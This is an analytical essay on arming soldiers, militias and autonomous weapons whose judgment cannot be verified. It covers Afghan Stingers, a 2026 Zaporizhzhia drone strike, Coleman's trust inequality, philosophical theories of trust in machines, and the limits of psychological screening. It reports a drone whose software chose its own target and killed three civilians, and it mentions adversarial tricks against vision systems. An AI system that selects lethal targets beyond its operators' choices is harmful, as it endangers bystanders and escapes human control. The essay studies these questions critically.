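# Handing weapons to people or AI systems whose judgment cannot be verified

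## What does it mean to hand over a weapon without being able to check the judgment behind it?

Handing over a weapon here means giving another agent both the means to use force and the authority to decide when to use it. Armies do this with every soldier they arm. Governments do it when they supply foreign militias, and some militaries now do it with machines that find and attack targets without an operator. Delegating force in this way is hard to justify because whoever does it shares responsibility for decisions that someone or something else will make later, in circumstances that nobody can fully describe beforehand.

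The most ordinary case is a recruit with a rifle. His instructors have watched him clean it and hit paper targets, and they have drilled him in the rules on whom he may shoot. But they haven't seen what he does at a checkpoint at night when a car comes toward him too fast, and he has to have the rifle before anyone can find out.

In the 1980s the United States gave Stingers, shoulder-fired missiles that home in on an aircraft's heat, to the Afghan rebels fighting the Soviet occupation. The Los Angeles Times, in *U.S. Bidding to Regain Missiles Sent to Afghans* (1993), reported that the rebels received roughly 1,000 and may have fired up to about 250. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, quotes a figure of 2,000, with some doubt about how many ever got past Pakistan. One official told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that the suppliers issued no second missile unless they saw that the rebels had used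 the first. From this check they could learn little about what a commander would do with a spare missile after the Soviets left. Richard Armitage, then a senior Pentagon official, acknowledged this, saying, "In the long term, we don't know." The rebel factions later turned on each other and, as Slate recounts, hundreds of unused Stingers went missing. By July 1993 the CIA was asking for $55 million to buy missiles back. They had originally cost $25,000 to $30,000 each and were now selling for upward of $100,000 on the black market.

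In the most recent case, on July 6, 2026, Russian forces sent about six small drones toward a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 km from the front line. *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, a Hindustan Times article relaying a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the operators designated no target at the site. Software on one drone chose a target as it approached, most likely propane tanks. The drone missed, struck the wall of an apartment building and killed three people.

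The evidence for this account comes from Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), another summary of the investigation, lists what they found: cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, no radio signals in flight, and a cheap Nvidia minicomputer. Reporters photographed that minicomputer in two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians does not appear in the newspaper's article. People chose the gas station and the drone then missed, so the strike is better evidence that someone left the final choice to software than that the software chose badly.

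People who hand over weapons as different as a rifle, a crate of missiles and a drone with a $249 computer must all act first, and they see only afterward what the person or AI system in control decides to do. A gunner who aims and fires a shell is in a different position, because no decisions remain once the shell has left the barrel.

### The terms

To delegate is to give another agent the authority and the means to decide when to use force. Judgment is the capacity to decide well in situations that no instruction foresaw, including when not to fire. A perfect score on the range shows that a recruit can shoot, but his instructors still don't know whether he can hold his fire when he should.

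Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will behave in a certain way, whatever the reason it does so, as when a gunner relies on a fuse. Trust involves more than reliance. *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, guidance on military AI, uses a 1998 definition by Rousseau and colleagues, in which trust is an intention to accept vulnerability because of positive expectations about another's intentions or behavior. Here, trust means accepting vulnerability to another because of positive expectations about its conduct. Theories differ on what else trust requires and on whether people can ever trust a machine or only rely on it. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that make trust in an agent well placed, whether or not anyone trusts it. For example, a pilot can distrust a guidance system that works well, and a government can trust a militia leader who means to sell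 its missiles.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (US Department of Defense, 2023) and *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2026) define it in nearly the same words, and neither definition requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC, a humanitarian body with a mandate to promote the laws of war, counts even a land mine, because it goes off when its sensor detects something that fits a general description of a target, not when a person decides to fire it. A drone that only keeps its lock on a vehicle an operator has chosen does not count.

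These cases are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Under the US wording, a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator chooses a particular formation of tanks and leaves the rest to the weapon. A general class of object, such as one model of tank, is too broad to count as the operator's choice. By that test the Zaporizhzhia drone looks autonomous, because its operators had given it a place and a category but no particular object. Someone could answer that people chose the gas station as the target and the software settled only the aim point. King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021) treats autonomy as a matter of degree for similar reasons. For delegation, the relevant question is how much was still undecided when the last human gave up control.

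### Why nobody can read a learned system

Many automatic weapons follow rules that an engineer wrote down, such as firing if an object is moving faster than a certain speed and heading for the ship. Anyone who has the rules can work out what the weapon will do with a given sensor reading.

A learned system has no such rule to consult. Its developers use pictures to teach it categories such as "military truck" or "person." Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian report on the Zaporizhzhia strike, puts the number of pictures in the thousands. The program converts each picture to a grid of numbers, then multiplies and adds these with a very large set of other numbers, its parameters, to produce a score for each category. The parameters start out more or less random, so the scores are useless at first. Training adjusts every parameter slightly to make the scores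 less wrong, and repeats this until the right category usually scores highest. Engineers don't choose the individual parameters, and if they printed them all out, they would find no line like "white cylinder standing next to a building."

A system is opaque when one can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. The Zaporizhzhia module is a good example because it was unencrypted, so specialists could examine the code and tell which kinds of object its makers had trained it to attack. But a list of categories does not show what else the system might classify as a propane tank, such as a water heater on a roof or a tanker truck seen from an odd angle. To learn that, someone has to show the system a great many pictures and check its outputs.

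Opacity and autonomy are separate properties. Whoever lays a contact mine cannot know who will step on it but knows what will happen when somebody does. The user of a weapon controlled by machine learning may know neither. The ICRC objects that users of any autonomous weapon do not know who will trigger it, and it proposes strict limits on the use of all such weapons. It wants to ban those whose functioning and effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. Opacity alone does not distinguish a machine from a soldier, because nobody can read a recruit's next decision from his neurons either.

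### Three things "cannot be verified" may mean

An agent's judgment is verified when the evidence is strong enough to predict how the agent will act under the conditions of actual use. People who complain that an agent's judgment "cannot be verified" may mean quite different situations.

Sometimes people have a way to check the judgment but lack the time, money or will to use it. A supplier might not ask around about a militia commander, or a developer might not test targeting software on images of the city where it will be used. The remedy is to check, and anyone who hands over the weapon without checking needs an excuse, such as an emergency.

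In other cases, people have checked as well as they know how, but current methods are not good enough. The US Department of Defense requires "best-available" methods for testing changes to a weapon's software. It also makes one of its officials responsible for overseeing the development of new methods, which would be unnecessary if the existing ones were good enough. The remedy in these cases is research, and the hard part is deciding what to do with the weapon until better methods exist.

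The strongest claim is that no method could verify judgment. A serious argument for this is that judgment concerns situations that no instruction foresaw, and a tester cannot list situations that nobody has foreseen. Nobody investigating an Afghan commander in 1986 could have observed what he would do in 1993, when the government in Kabul had been overthrown and a single missile was worth a great deal of money.

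But this claim is easy to overstate. Verified judgment, as defined above, requires strong enough evidence, not certainty about someone's future conduct, which is unattainable. Anyone who says verification is impossible in principle must therefore show that the evidence could never become strong enough for the decision in hand, which is much harder than showing that it will always be incomplete. A developer in a hurry also has an incentive to claim that nobody could check what he has not checked.

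### How much confidence is enough?

How strong the evidence must be depends on what is at stake. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, a paper from the early 1980s, the sociologist James Coleman gives as his first example of placing trust a London merchant banker who takes a telephone call on a Friday afternoon. A Norwegian shipowner needs £200,000 within half an hour, or an Amsterdam shipyard will keep his ship over the weekend. The banker arranges the payment in minutes, without a contract or any other paperwork.

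Coleman's view is that the banker has placed a bet, and that three quantities settle whether it is a good one: the chance p that the other party honors the trust, the gain G if it does, and the loss L if it does not. Declining the bet brings neither gain nor loss. On average, placing trust brings in pG and costs (1 − p)L, so it pays when

pG > (1 − p)L, or, after rearranging, p/(1 − p) > L/G.

Solving this trust inequality for p gives a threshold of L/(L + G). Suppose a commander estimates that the harm from a misused weapon would be 999 times as great as the benefit of having the weapon in the field. The handover is then worthwhile only if p exceeds 0.999, which means fewer than one failure in a thousand. If the harm is only 9 times the benefit, p must exceed 0.9, which means fewer than one failure in ten. A handover can therefore become acceptable through better grounds for confidence in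 the agent or through a smaller possible loss, and reducing the loss requires no insight into the agent.

A small risk for each weapon can add up to a large risk for a whole shipment. Suppose each of 1,000 missiles has a 0.999 chance of staying out of the wrong hands, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.37, so it is more likely than not that at least one will be diverted.

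The larger difficulty is that the armer does not know p. Coleman noticed that p is often the least well known of the three quantities, and he quotes the banker's own description of his work as "a simple mathematical equation with one unknown quantity." The banker gathers information about shipowners until his estimate of p is well above or well below the threshold. Nobody has managed to do this where judgment is unverified. Suppose the best anyone can establish about a drone is that p lies between 0.95 and 0.9999. If the loss is 9 times the gain, the whole range is above the threshold, so the uncertainty does not affect the decision. If the loss is 999 times the gain, the expected result runs from a gain of about 0.9G at the top of the range to a loss of about 49G at the bottom, so the inequality cannot determine whether to arm the drone.

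One can always calculate with a best guess for p, the probability that the agent is trustworthy. This is formally correct, and a commander who has to decide tonight may have nothing better, but the answer then reflects the guesser more than the agent with the weapon. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust*, a study of network marketing, describes how recruiters tell stories that change what a newcomer expects to gain and lose, until joining becomes the rational choice by Coleman's formula. An arms developer with something to sell, or a general who badly wants the weapon, can shift the estimate of p in the same way.

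Coleman's banker also differs from most people who hand over weapons because he risks his own firm's money. The three people who died in Zaporizhzhia had not chosen to take the risk. An armer can and should count harm to strangers as part of L, but the inequality then shows only that the bet is good by the armer's own estimates. It doesn't show that the armer was entitled to risk other people's lives.

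Some moral objections to delegation do not fit into the calculation. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* calls for human control that preserves human agency and moral responsibility in decisions to use force, with a close connection between what the user intends and what the weapon does in a particular attack. A person who holds this view may object to a machine choosing whom to kill even when p is 1 and the machine never errs. Adding a term for lost human agency to L would not capture this objection, because a large enough G can outweigh any finite term, and the objector believes that no military advantage would make the delegation acceptable.

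## Can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

Coleman's inequality includes the probability that the other party will honor the trust, but not their reason for doing so. It makes no difference to the formula whether the shipowner repays the banker because he is honest or because he fears that no bank in London will lend to him again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* calls such theories "risk-assessment views." On these views, to trust someone is to judge that the risk of relying on them is low. Machines then pose no special puzzle, because a commander who has good reason to expect a drone to behave trusts it in the same sense that he trusts a sergeant.

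Most philosophers who write about trust think this leaves out what separates trust from mere reliance. Most of the things they propose as the missing element are things a machine does not have.

### Good will, interests and commitments

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier gives the example of a shop where someone has poisoned the food. The customers may have nowhere else to go, so they keep buying and count on the new security guards to frighten poisoners away. They still rely on their fellow shoppers but no longer trust them because, according to Baier, they have lost confidence in other people's good will. One can rely on a person's habits, fear or greed, but trusting someone means depending on that person's good will.

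Trust and reliance differ in how they can fail. Baier writes that people who trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed." Kant's neighbors relied on his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

An autonomous weapon has no good or ill will toward anyone. *Contextual Trust* (2023) concludes that Baier's theory, which defines trust as reliance on another's good will, rules out trust in algorithms just as it rules out trust in chairs. Baier observes that soldiers who lay down their arms and put out a white flag trust their enemies not to fire. She allows that the good will involved may be minimal, but a soldier who surrenders to another person counts on at least that much. If he surrenders to a drone, he is relying on a developer to have included white flags in the training images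 and on the camera to pick his out.

Baier also noticed that trust usually leaves the trusted person some discretion. She describes a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting. He may have perfect good will, but he has acted in an untrustworthy way because nobody entrusted him with the decor. She says normal people pick up the cues that show how far their task extends. A soldier ordered to hold a bridge understands without being told that he shouldn't burn down the village beside it. With a machine, someone has to make sure it stays within such limits, including those nobody thought to mention.

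Not everyone accepts that good will is what separates trust from reliance. The philosopher Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting good will. Villagers could likewise trust a foreign patrol for its discipline, without expecting it to be fond of them.

Russell Hardin based trustworthiness on self-interest instead. A trustworthy person, in his account, wants to keep a relationship going and therefore "encapsulates" the other party's interests, treating them as part of his own. The account suits arms suppliers, who often know little about a militia leader beyond his interests. While the Soviets were in Afghanistan, a rebel commander who wanted more Stingers had a reason to use the ones he had as his suppliers wished. He lost that reason once the deliveries stopped. A missile or a drone has no stake in any relationship and loses nothing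 if its operator stops using it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests Hardin's theory with a sexist employer who treats the women who work for him well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He serves enough of their interests to satisfy Hardin, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reason. The example suggests that Hardin has described reliability in people rather than trustworthiness. A machine fails Hardin's test whether it measures reliability or trustworthiness. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025), which considers both Hardin and Baier, concludes that many accounts of interpersonal trust rule out trust in AI.

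Katherine Hawley dropped motives from her account of trust. On her view, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to keep it. If one partner cooks every night, the other may come to rely on dinner, but has no reason to feel betrayed if the cook stops without ever having committed to it. Commitments can be implicit or unwelcome, and they can come with a role. A soldier who spares prisoners only because he fears a court-martial still keeps his commitment, so in that respect he is trustworthy.

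Machines cannot be trusted even on Hawley's theory, which seems the most favorable to them because it does not depend on motives. The theory requires a commitment, and a machine cannot make one. Nobody thinks a bookshelf has a commitment to hold books, and nobody blames it when it falls off the wall. If an army assigns a drone to guard a road, the officer who put it there has the commitment to guard the road properly.

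The philosopher Andrew Kirton uses a shipwreck to object to Hawley. The officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men struggled in the water. One enlisted man trusted the navy rescuers to ignore their duty to pick up officers first, and he felt betrayed when they followed it. If Kirton is right, people sometimes trust others to recognize that a rule gives the wrong answer in a particular case and to break their commitment to it. This is close to what judgment means in a soldier, and a theory based only on whether he keeps his commitments would leave it out.

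### Trusting a rope

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen argues that we can trust things that are not agents. He thinks climbers mean it literally when they say they trust a rope. For Nguyen, to trust something is to rely on it while no longer asking whether it will hold. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes has to rely on the ground to bear his weight, but he does not trust it, so he tests each step. When the ground is firm, he trusts it and walks along thinking about something else.

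Nguyen argues that a climber can feel betrayed by a rope because he has made it part of his own way of acting, so its failure is like the failure of his hands or his memory. Nguyen does not claim that the rope deserves moral blame, and he describes this as one form of trust alongside the forms people direct at each other.

Soldiers can trust a drone in this way, and many probably will after it has worked for a few months, but that doesn't settle whether they should. Nguyen argues that limited beings have to stop questioning most of what they depend on. This is true of floors and calendars, but questioning a weapon may prevent a wrongful engagement. An operator who watches the video feed with a finger on the abort button relies on the drone without trusting it in this sense, and his commander may well prefer that.

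### Performance and moral character

Researchers who study organizations tend to ask a more practical question: what makes people willing to trust? *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which presents the standard model, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. This willingness depends on how the truster rates the other's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in the matter at hand, benevolence is wanting to do good to the truster apart from any profit in it, and integrity is keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable. The ratings can differ, as when soldiers consider an officer able and upright but think he cares little for them.

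A machine can have ability but not benevolence, and it can have integrity only in part. Software can follow a rule more strictly than any human, for example by never attacking inside a marked area. But it does not hold the rule as a principle, and it would keep following the rule after the rule no longer served its purpose.

The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman found a similar division in ordinary language. As Wood reports in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), they studied how people use words related to trust and found four groups, which they labeled reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. The first two make up performance trust and the last two moral trust. People mostly look for performance in machines, but they look for both performance and moral qualities in each other.

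Wood uses the division to show why a single score for trustworthiness can mislead. Suppose, to add invented numbers to his example, that two targeting systems each find 100 enemy vehicles. One strikes 95, while the other strikes 80 and holds fire in 15 further cases because its safeguards detected civilians nearby. The second system is less reliable at striking, but holding fire may be the better conduct, since the law of war often requires an attacker not to strike. Wood adds that whether a system is trustworthy depends on the mission. Peacekeepers might find a purely offensive drone untrustworthy, while an army fighting another army might trust the same drone because it is good at killing enemies.

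An engineer could reply that restraint is just part of performing well, once the job is better described. If the task is to strike vehicles unless civilians are nearby, the second system is more reliable, and talking about its moral character adds nothing. This seems right whenever someone can write down when to hold fire, and it replaces an obscure question about a machine's ethics with one that a tester can examine. But judgment is needed in the cases nobody wrote down, and for those the engineer has no fuller description of the job to offer.

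### The quarrel over the word

Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarizes his reasoning. On a rational account, trust is a prediction of future behavior based only on past behavior. AI can meet this account, but Ryan thinks it describes mere reliance. On affective and normative accounts, trust also depends on the other party's intentions, which distinguish betrayal from disappointment. Ryan argues that AI cannot meet these accounts because it has no intentions of the right sort.

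Some writers also worry that talk of trustworthy AI encourages people to treat these systems as if they were people, which distorts the public's understanding of what they can do (*Healthy Distrust in AI systems*, 2025). *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) accepts this danger but still uses "trust" in a broader sense. So do Balis and O'Neill (2022) in *Trust in AI*, a study of military command from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank. They adapt the concept so that positive expectations about how a system will behave can be enough for trust, whatever one thinks about its motives.

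Two other proposals try to make the broader sense of trust precise. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues, 2021) ties trust to a contract, meaning a stated expectation of what the system will do. The contract for a targeting program might be that it tells tanks from buses in daylight. Trust is warranted when it results from the system's ability to keep the contract. A commander whose confidence comes from a sales video, and who would be just as confident in a defective version, has unwarranted trust even if the weapon works well.

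The proposal has the great merit of being checkable, but only if the contract is specific. We can test whether a system tells tanks from buses in daylight, though a contract limited to that covers very little. A contract that the system never attacks anyone it shouldn't covers everything, but it is nearly impossible to test because it includes all the situations nobody has foreseen.

In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp (2023) argue that being trustworthy means having a strong disposition to meet one's obligations, and that an artifact's obligations come from its function. A heart ought to pump blood, so this kind of "ought" does not require a mind. This partly answers Ryan, because a machine that fails to perform its function has malfunctioned, which is worse than departing from a forecast.

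A weapon can be trustworthy by the standard of its function and still endanger everybody near the target, because the function itself can be bad. The drone in Zaporizhzhia malfunctioned by missing the propane tanks. If it had hit them and set off an explosion next to the apartments, it would have done exactly what its makers built it to do. A contract can also set a bad standard if the wrong person writes it.

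Much of this disagreement is about words. Ryan and Jacovi could agree on every fact about a drone, including its error rate in fog, and still disagree about whether to say that its operator trusts it. The substantive question is whether a machine's lack of motives makes a practical difference. Motives matter in people because they are evidence of how someone will act in untested situations. A soldier who badly wants not to kill children will probably look twice at a small figure on a roof, even if no drill ever covered roofs. If nothing in a machine provides similar evidence, then an equally good record supports less confidence about what the machine will do in a new situation.

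### Roff and Danks on autonomous weapons

The political theorist Heather Roff and the philosopher David Danks published an argument on this point in 2018, and their slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, give its main steps. For them, an autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, recognizes and responds to shifts in context, and makes plans that reach beyond its immediate goal. They thought no such weapons existed yet but expected them in the near future. A land mine, which the ICRC counts as autonomous, would not qualify.

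Put in the form of premises, the argument runs as follows.

Premise 1: Predictive trust, which rests only on a record of reliable behavior, works in contexts that are already known.

Premise 2: Contexts in war change rapidly, and training cannot include them all.

The third premise is that a truly autonomous weapon adapts to new contexts and can do new things even in familiar ones, so soldiers can hardly know what it will do.

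The first conclusion is that predictive trust is not enough for such a weapon. Soldiers need interpersonal trust, which comes from understanding another's values, beliefs and dispositions. With that understanding, they know why the other acts, and so what to expect somewhere neither has been before.

Premise 4: The way armed forces now buy weapons, train with them and deploy them gives soldiers no chance to gain this understanding.

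Second conclusion: Soldiers currently have no route to the kind of trust that they would need.

In the slides, the pair add that the more autonomy a weapon has, the less soldiers can trust it, a consequence they call paradoxical. Ordinary equipment such as a rifle doesn't raise this problem, because it behaves as it does for purely mechanical reasons and soldiers only need it to work.

Roff and Danks suggest three remedies and wonder whether armies may need all of them. A specialist soldier could act as the weapon's handler, much like a dog handler. The weapon could train with the full unit, from boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Or the armed forces could change how they develop and acquire such weapons, so that everyone involved understands the weapons and their uses.

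Premise 1 is hard to dispute. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks says that engineers are very good at building systems that are reliable in particular contexts. These systems are not necessarily good at identifying their context or noticing when it has changed.

Premise 2 is true of war as a whole but not of every job in it. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles over open sea deals with a small range of situations, since few harmless objects fly at a ship that fast. Sailors don't need to know the gun's values to rely on it. Defenders of narrow weapons can say that they need only predictive trust, and Roff and Danks need not disagree, because such a gun falls outside their definition. This reply doesn't refute their argument, but it does mean that the argument doesn't apply to many existing weapons.

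Even with a narrow weapon, however, somebody has to know that it is in the context its record covers, and an enemy will do his best to create conditions outside that context. Danks mentions that a few pieces of tape can make the vision software in many self-driving cars mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. He expects adversaries to try very hard to construct such situations for weapons, and he thinks there will always be a way to do it. The Zaporizhzhia drone was also narrow, as far as the investigators could tell, and it was so dangerous because of where people sent it. Soldiers and civilians therefore also have to count on the judgment of whoever decides where to use a narrow weapon.

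Premise 3 depends largely on what soldiers have to predict. Danks imagines telling a robot to clear a room of hostile forces without knowing how it will move through the room or whom it will consider hostile. Soldiers need to predict its targets, but not knowing its route is mostly harmless. Similarly, people can't predict a strong chess program's next move, but they can predict that it will be legal. A weapon might surprise its operators in many ways while keeping to the few limits that matter. Wood describes an opaque system that testers have tried under many conditions and that always held back when targets were unclear. He thinks soldiers could reasonably regard it as capable, reliable and even, somewhat awkwardly, ethical.

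The slides distinguish autonomy in planning from autonomy in learning. If a weapon makes its own plans but its software stays fixed, the plans may be new, but the system making them is the one that was tested. A weapon that keeps learning in the field changes after testing, so Premise 3 is strongest for weapons of this kind.

The argument for the first conclusion assumes that soldiers have interpersonal trust in each other. Often they do, but a replacement may join a platoon at night and stand guard before anyone has learned much about his values. The others count on him because of his training and role, which fits Hawley's account better than Roff and Danks's. American service members also seem to judge machines by criteria other than values. According to Lushenko's *Trust but verify* (2024), their trust in working with AI rests on technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory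 oversight. This is evidence of which criteria soldiers use, but it doesn't show that those criteria are good enough.

A deeper difficulty is that interpersonal trust in a weapon may not be possible at all. Even according to the slides, these weapons do not have human beliefs, desires or reasons. If trust requires good will, boot camp will not produce it. The best way to save the argument is to take "values" to mean facts about a machine's dispositions, such as how many bystanders it will put at risk to destroy a rocket launcher. This could fit the interview, where Danks wants to know what a system prioritizes, how it "values the world" and which actions are open to it. Someone who knew a machine's dispositions could often predict what it would do in a place where nobody had tested it. But this is still prediction, based on a model of the system's choices instead of a list of its past results.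 On this reading, Roff and Danks are asking for better evidence about the machine, which soldiers could have without the kind of relationship Baier describes.

Premise 4 concerns institutions, which can change. The British guidance *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?* links the argument to Joint Service Publication 936, a Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024. The directive requires staff who understand how an AI system behaves and where its limits are, designs that operators can interpret, and assessment throughout the system's life. If the ministry does this, its soldiers will know more about their weapons than Roff and Danks assumed. But they could understand a system's documented limits and still not know which aim it will put first when two conflict.

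A handler and months of shared training would make soldiers familiar with a weapon, but familiarity can increase their trust faster than it improves their predictions of what the weapon will do. Wood, who models the users of such weapons on animal handlers, grants that pet owners often trust an animal more than an expert would and do not always predict its behavior better. Changing how armed forces develop and buy weapons looks more promising, because developers can build a system so that others can find out its priorities, and buyers can refuse any system whose priorities can't be found out.

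### What depends on the choice of theory

The theory of trust one adopts determines what counts as evidence. Risk-assessment theorists, and Jacovi and colleagues, would collect test results and consider a motive only if it improved the forecast. Simion and Kelp would also want to know what the weapon is for. A follower of Baier or Hardin has to investigate motives and interests, and a follower of Hawley has to find out who has committed to do what. A militia commander can be investigated in these ways, but an investigator who tries this with a drone will find nothing and has to turn to the people behind it. Nguyen's theory describes what trusting is like and leaves open when a person should do it, so the fact that a crew has stopped questioning its drone is no evidence that the drone is safe.

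"Trustworthy AI" can therefore be a claim about a system or about its makers. The European Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, as Wood quotes them, describe trust partly as a set of beliefs about "benevolence, competence, integrity, and predictability." Software can have competence and predictability, but benevolence and integrity in the full sense belong to developers, commanders and officials, so the definition treats two different subjects as one.

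The philosopher Sanford Goldberg thinks the trust is placed in the makers. When a phone fails and its owner feels betrayed, he says, the feeling is really directed at the company. Nguyen responds with the example of a climber who wants to know whether an old rope will still hold him, however good the manufacturer's intentions were. The makers of a learned system often cannot interpret it either, so an honest company can unknowingly deliver a faulty targeting program. A dishonest company can also deliver one that happens to work, so evidence about a company's honesty does not establish whether its program works, or vice versa. Balis and O'Neill expect that in mature uses of AI, people will most likely be trusting both the system and its provider.

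Trusting the makers is also complicated, because they are usually a company or a ministry. In *Trusting groups*, Bennett (2023) reports that Hawley doubted whether the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups. If she was right, someone who says he trusts an arms manufacturer mostly means that he relies on its incentives, its inspectors and the threat of lawsuits. That reliance may be sound, but it is the same attitude that Ryan allows toward the machine.

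Lawyers tend to avoid the word "trust" when discussing AI. In *Reconciling Trust and Control*, McFarland observes that AI developers usually talk about making AI trustworthy, while legal discussions ask how humans can keep control of it. Trust involves accepting some uncertainty about what the system will do, while control calls for an operator who can guide it. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) objects to the language of trust on political grounds. It examines British, American and Australian defense documents and argues that their focus on building trustworthy systems pushes aside the question of whom the armed forces will use them against, and why.

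There is a similar criticism in the philosophy of trust. Baier and Hardin both treat trust as a three-part relation, in which one party trusts another with something or to do something. Calling something "trustworthy" without saying more leaves out who is trusting it. The operators who launched the Zaporizhzhia drone may have had grounds to trust it to find a fuel tank, but the families in the apartment building were not trusting anyone, because they had not accepted any vulnerability to the drone.

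## How do states justify arming people whose judgment they cannot inspect?

States have always armed people without being able to verify their judgment. An army could not deploy anyone if it first had to know how each recruit would act at a night checkpoint. Armies instead put recruits through a series of steps, none of which reveals their judgment, and rely on each step to catch some of what the others miss. When a government defends its decision to arm a particular soldier, it is therefore mostly defending this process and only partly making a claim about the soldier.

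### What each step contributes

Armed forces and police select people, train them, supervise them, punish them, promote them gradually and keep the power to take their weapons back.

States use criminal records, interviews and questionnaires to reject some recruits before they ever get a weapon. This selection raises the average of Coleman's p, the chance that an agent honors the trust placed in it, but it may reveal little about any one recruit.

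Training makes soldiers behave more alike and leaves fewer situations to their judgment. A recruit who has practiced stopping a speeding car fifty times has less to work out when one comes toward him. Training also lets instructors watch him for months while he fires only blanks.

Supervisors continue to watch recruits under real conditions. A sergeant at a checkpoint sees how a recruit behaves when he is tired and frightened, and can sometimes stop him before he does harm.

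The threat of punishment gives a soldier a reason to behave well whatever his motives are, so it works even if the army has misjudged his character. It has little effect on someone who expects to die in an attack or is confident no one will report him.

Gradual promotion extends a person's authority in small steps, and each step produces a record before the next. A lieutenant leads a platoon for some time before anyone considers giving him a battalion. But an ambitious officer has a reason to behave well until he gets the command he wants, and a good record in small matters may not carry over to large ones.

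The power to take a weapon back limits how long a mistake can last. If a soldier threatens his roommate, his company can lock up his rifle the same evening. The CIA could not do this with the Stingers in Afghanistan and had to bid for them against other buyers.

### How well screening predicts misconduct

Much of the research on psychological screening concerns police officers, whose later records researchers can compare with the questionnaires they filled in as candidates. *Personality Testing in Law Enforcement Employment Settings* (Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2004) combined published and unpublished studies and found a modest but statistically significant link between test results and job performance. The California Psychological Inventory, a questionnaire about normal personality, predicted performance best. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which psychologists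 first developed for psychiatric patients, did less well.

Later studies gave similar results. Caillouet, Boccaccini and colleagues (2010), in *Predictive Validity of the MMPI-2 PSY-5 Scales and Facets*, found small to medium effects when they used several scales from a revised Minnesota test to predict officers' employment outcomes. *Incremental Validity of the Multidimensional Personality Questionnaire* (2022), which used post-hire records for 397 officers, reports that adding a test of normal personality improved on the Minnesota test's predictions for 17 of 19 variables. Palo Alto University's *Fit to wear the badge?*, a summary of a 2019 study, goes further and calls the Minnesota and California tests effective for screening when psychologists use them together. This is compatible with a modest link, because a test can improve a department's hiring on average and still be a poor guide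 to a single candidate.

These findings have several limits. Job performance covers much more than misuse of a weapon, and a test that predicts who will get poor evaluations may not predict who will shoot someone without cause. The records also cover only the people whom departments hired, so nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have behaved with a gun. Since the candidates with the most alarming answers are missing, the tests may look weaker than they are. The results also apply to soldiers only loosely, because a police officer usually works in his own country in peacetime.

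Even a far better test would have trouble with rare dangers. Suppose 1 recruit in 1,000 is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous recruits but also, wrongly, 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 recruits, 100 are dangerous and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is 4,995 people. The chance that a flagged recruit is dangerous is therefore

90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 0.018, or less than 2%.

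Only a small share of flagged recruits are dangerous, because harmless recruits outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. People often expect the share to be near 90% because they confuse it with the share of dangerous recruits whom the test flags.

The test is still useful. If the army turns away everyone the test flags, 10 of the remaining 94,915 recruits are dangerous, or about 1 in 9,500, which is roughly nine-tenths less risk per armed recruit than without the test. But the army also rejects about 55 harmless people for each dangerous one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many applicants it has and how much damage one dangerous recruit could do.

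The trade-off is much worse with a test closer to the modestly accurate ones in use. If a test flagged only half of the dangerous recruits and 20% of the others (these numbers are invented), rejecting everyone flagged would turn away a fifth of the army's applicants and reduce the risk only to about 1 in 1,600.

The army could also give the 5,085 flagged recruits a second test. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, it flags 81 of the 90 dangerous recruits and about 250 of the harmless ones, so about a quarter of those flagged twice are dangerous. Far fewer harmless people lose their place, but 19 dangerous recruits now get through instead of 10. These figures also depend on the tests being independent, and a second questionnaire of the same kind will probably be wrong about the same recruits as the first. A few months under an attentive sergeant would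 be a better second test, because he sees what a recruit does, while the questionnaires only record what the recruit says about himself.

### Nuclear duty

The United States takes this method furthest with the people who handle its nuclear weapons. The Personnel Reliability Program covers military members, civilians and contractors in nuclear positions. In an older directive, the Department of Defense gave the program's aim as "the highest possible standards of individual reliability." Under an older U.S. Air Force instruction, commanders certify people when they arrive at a base, before they do any nuclear work, and decertify and remove them if necessary.

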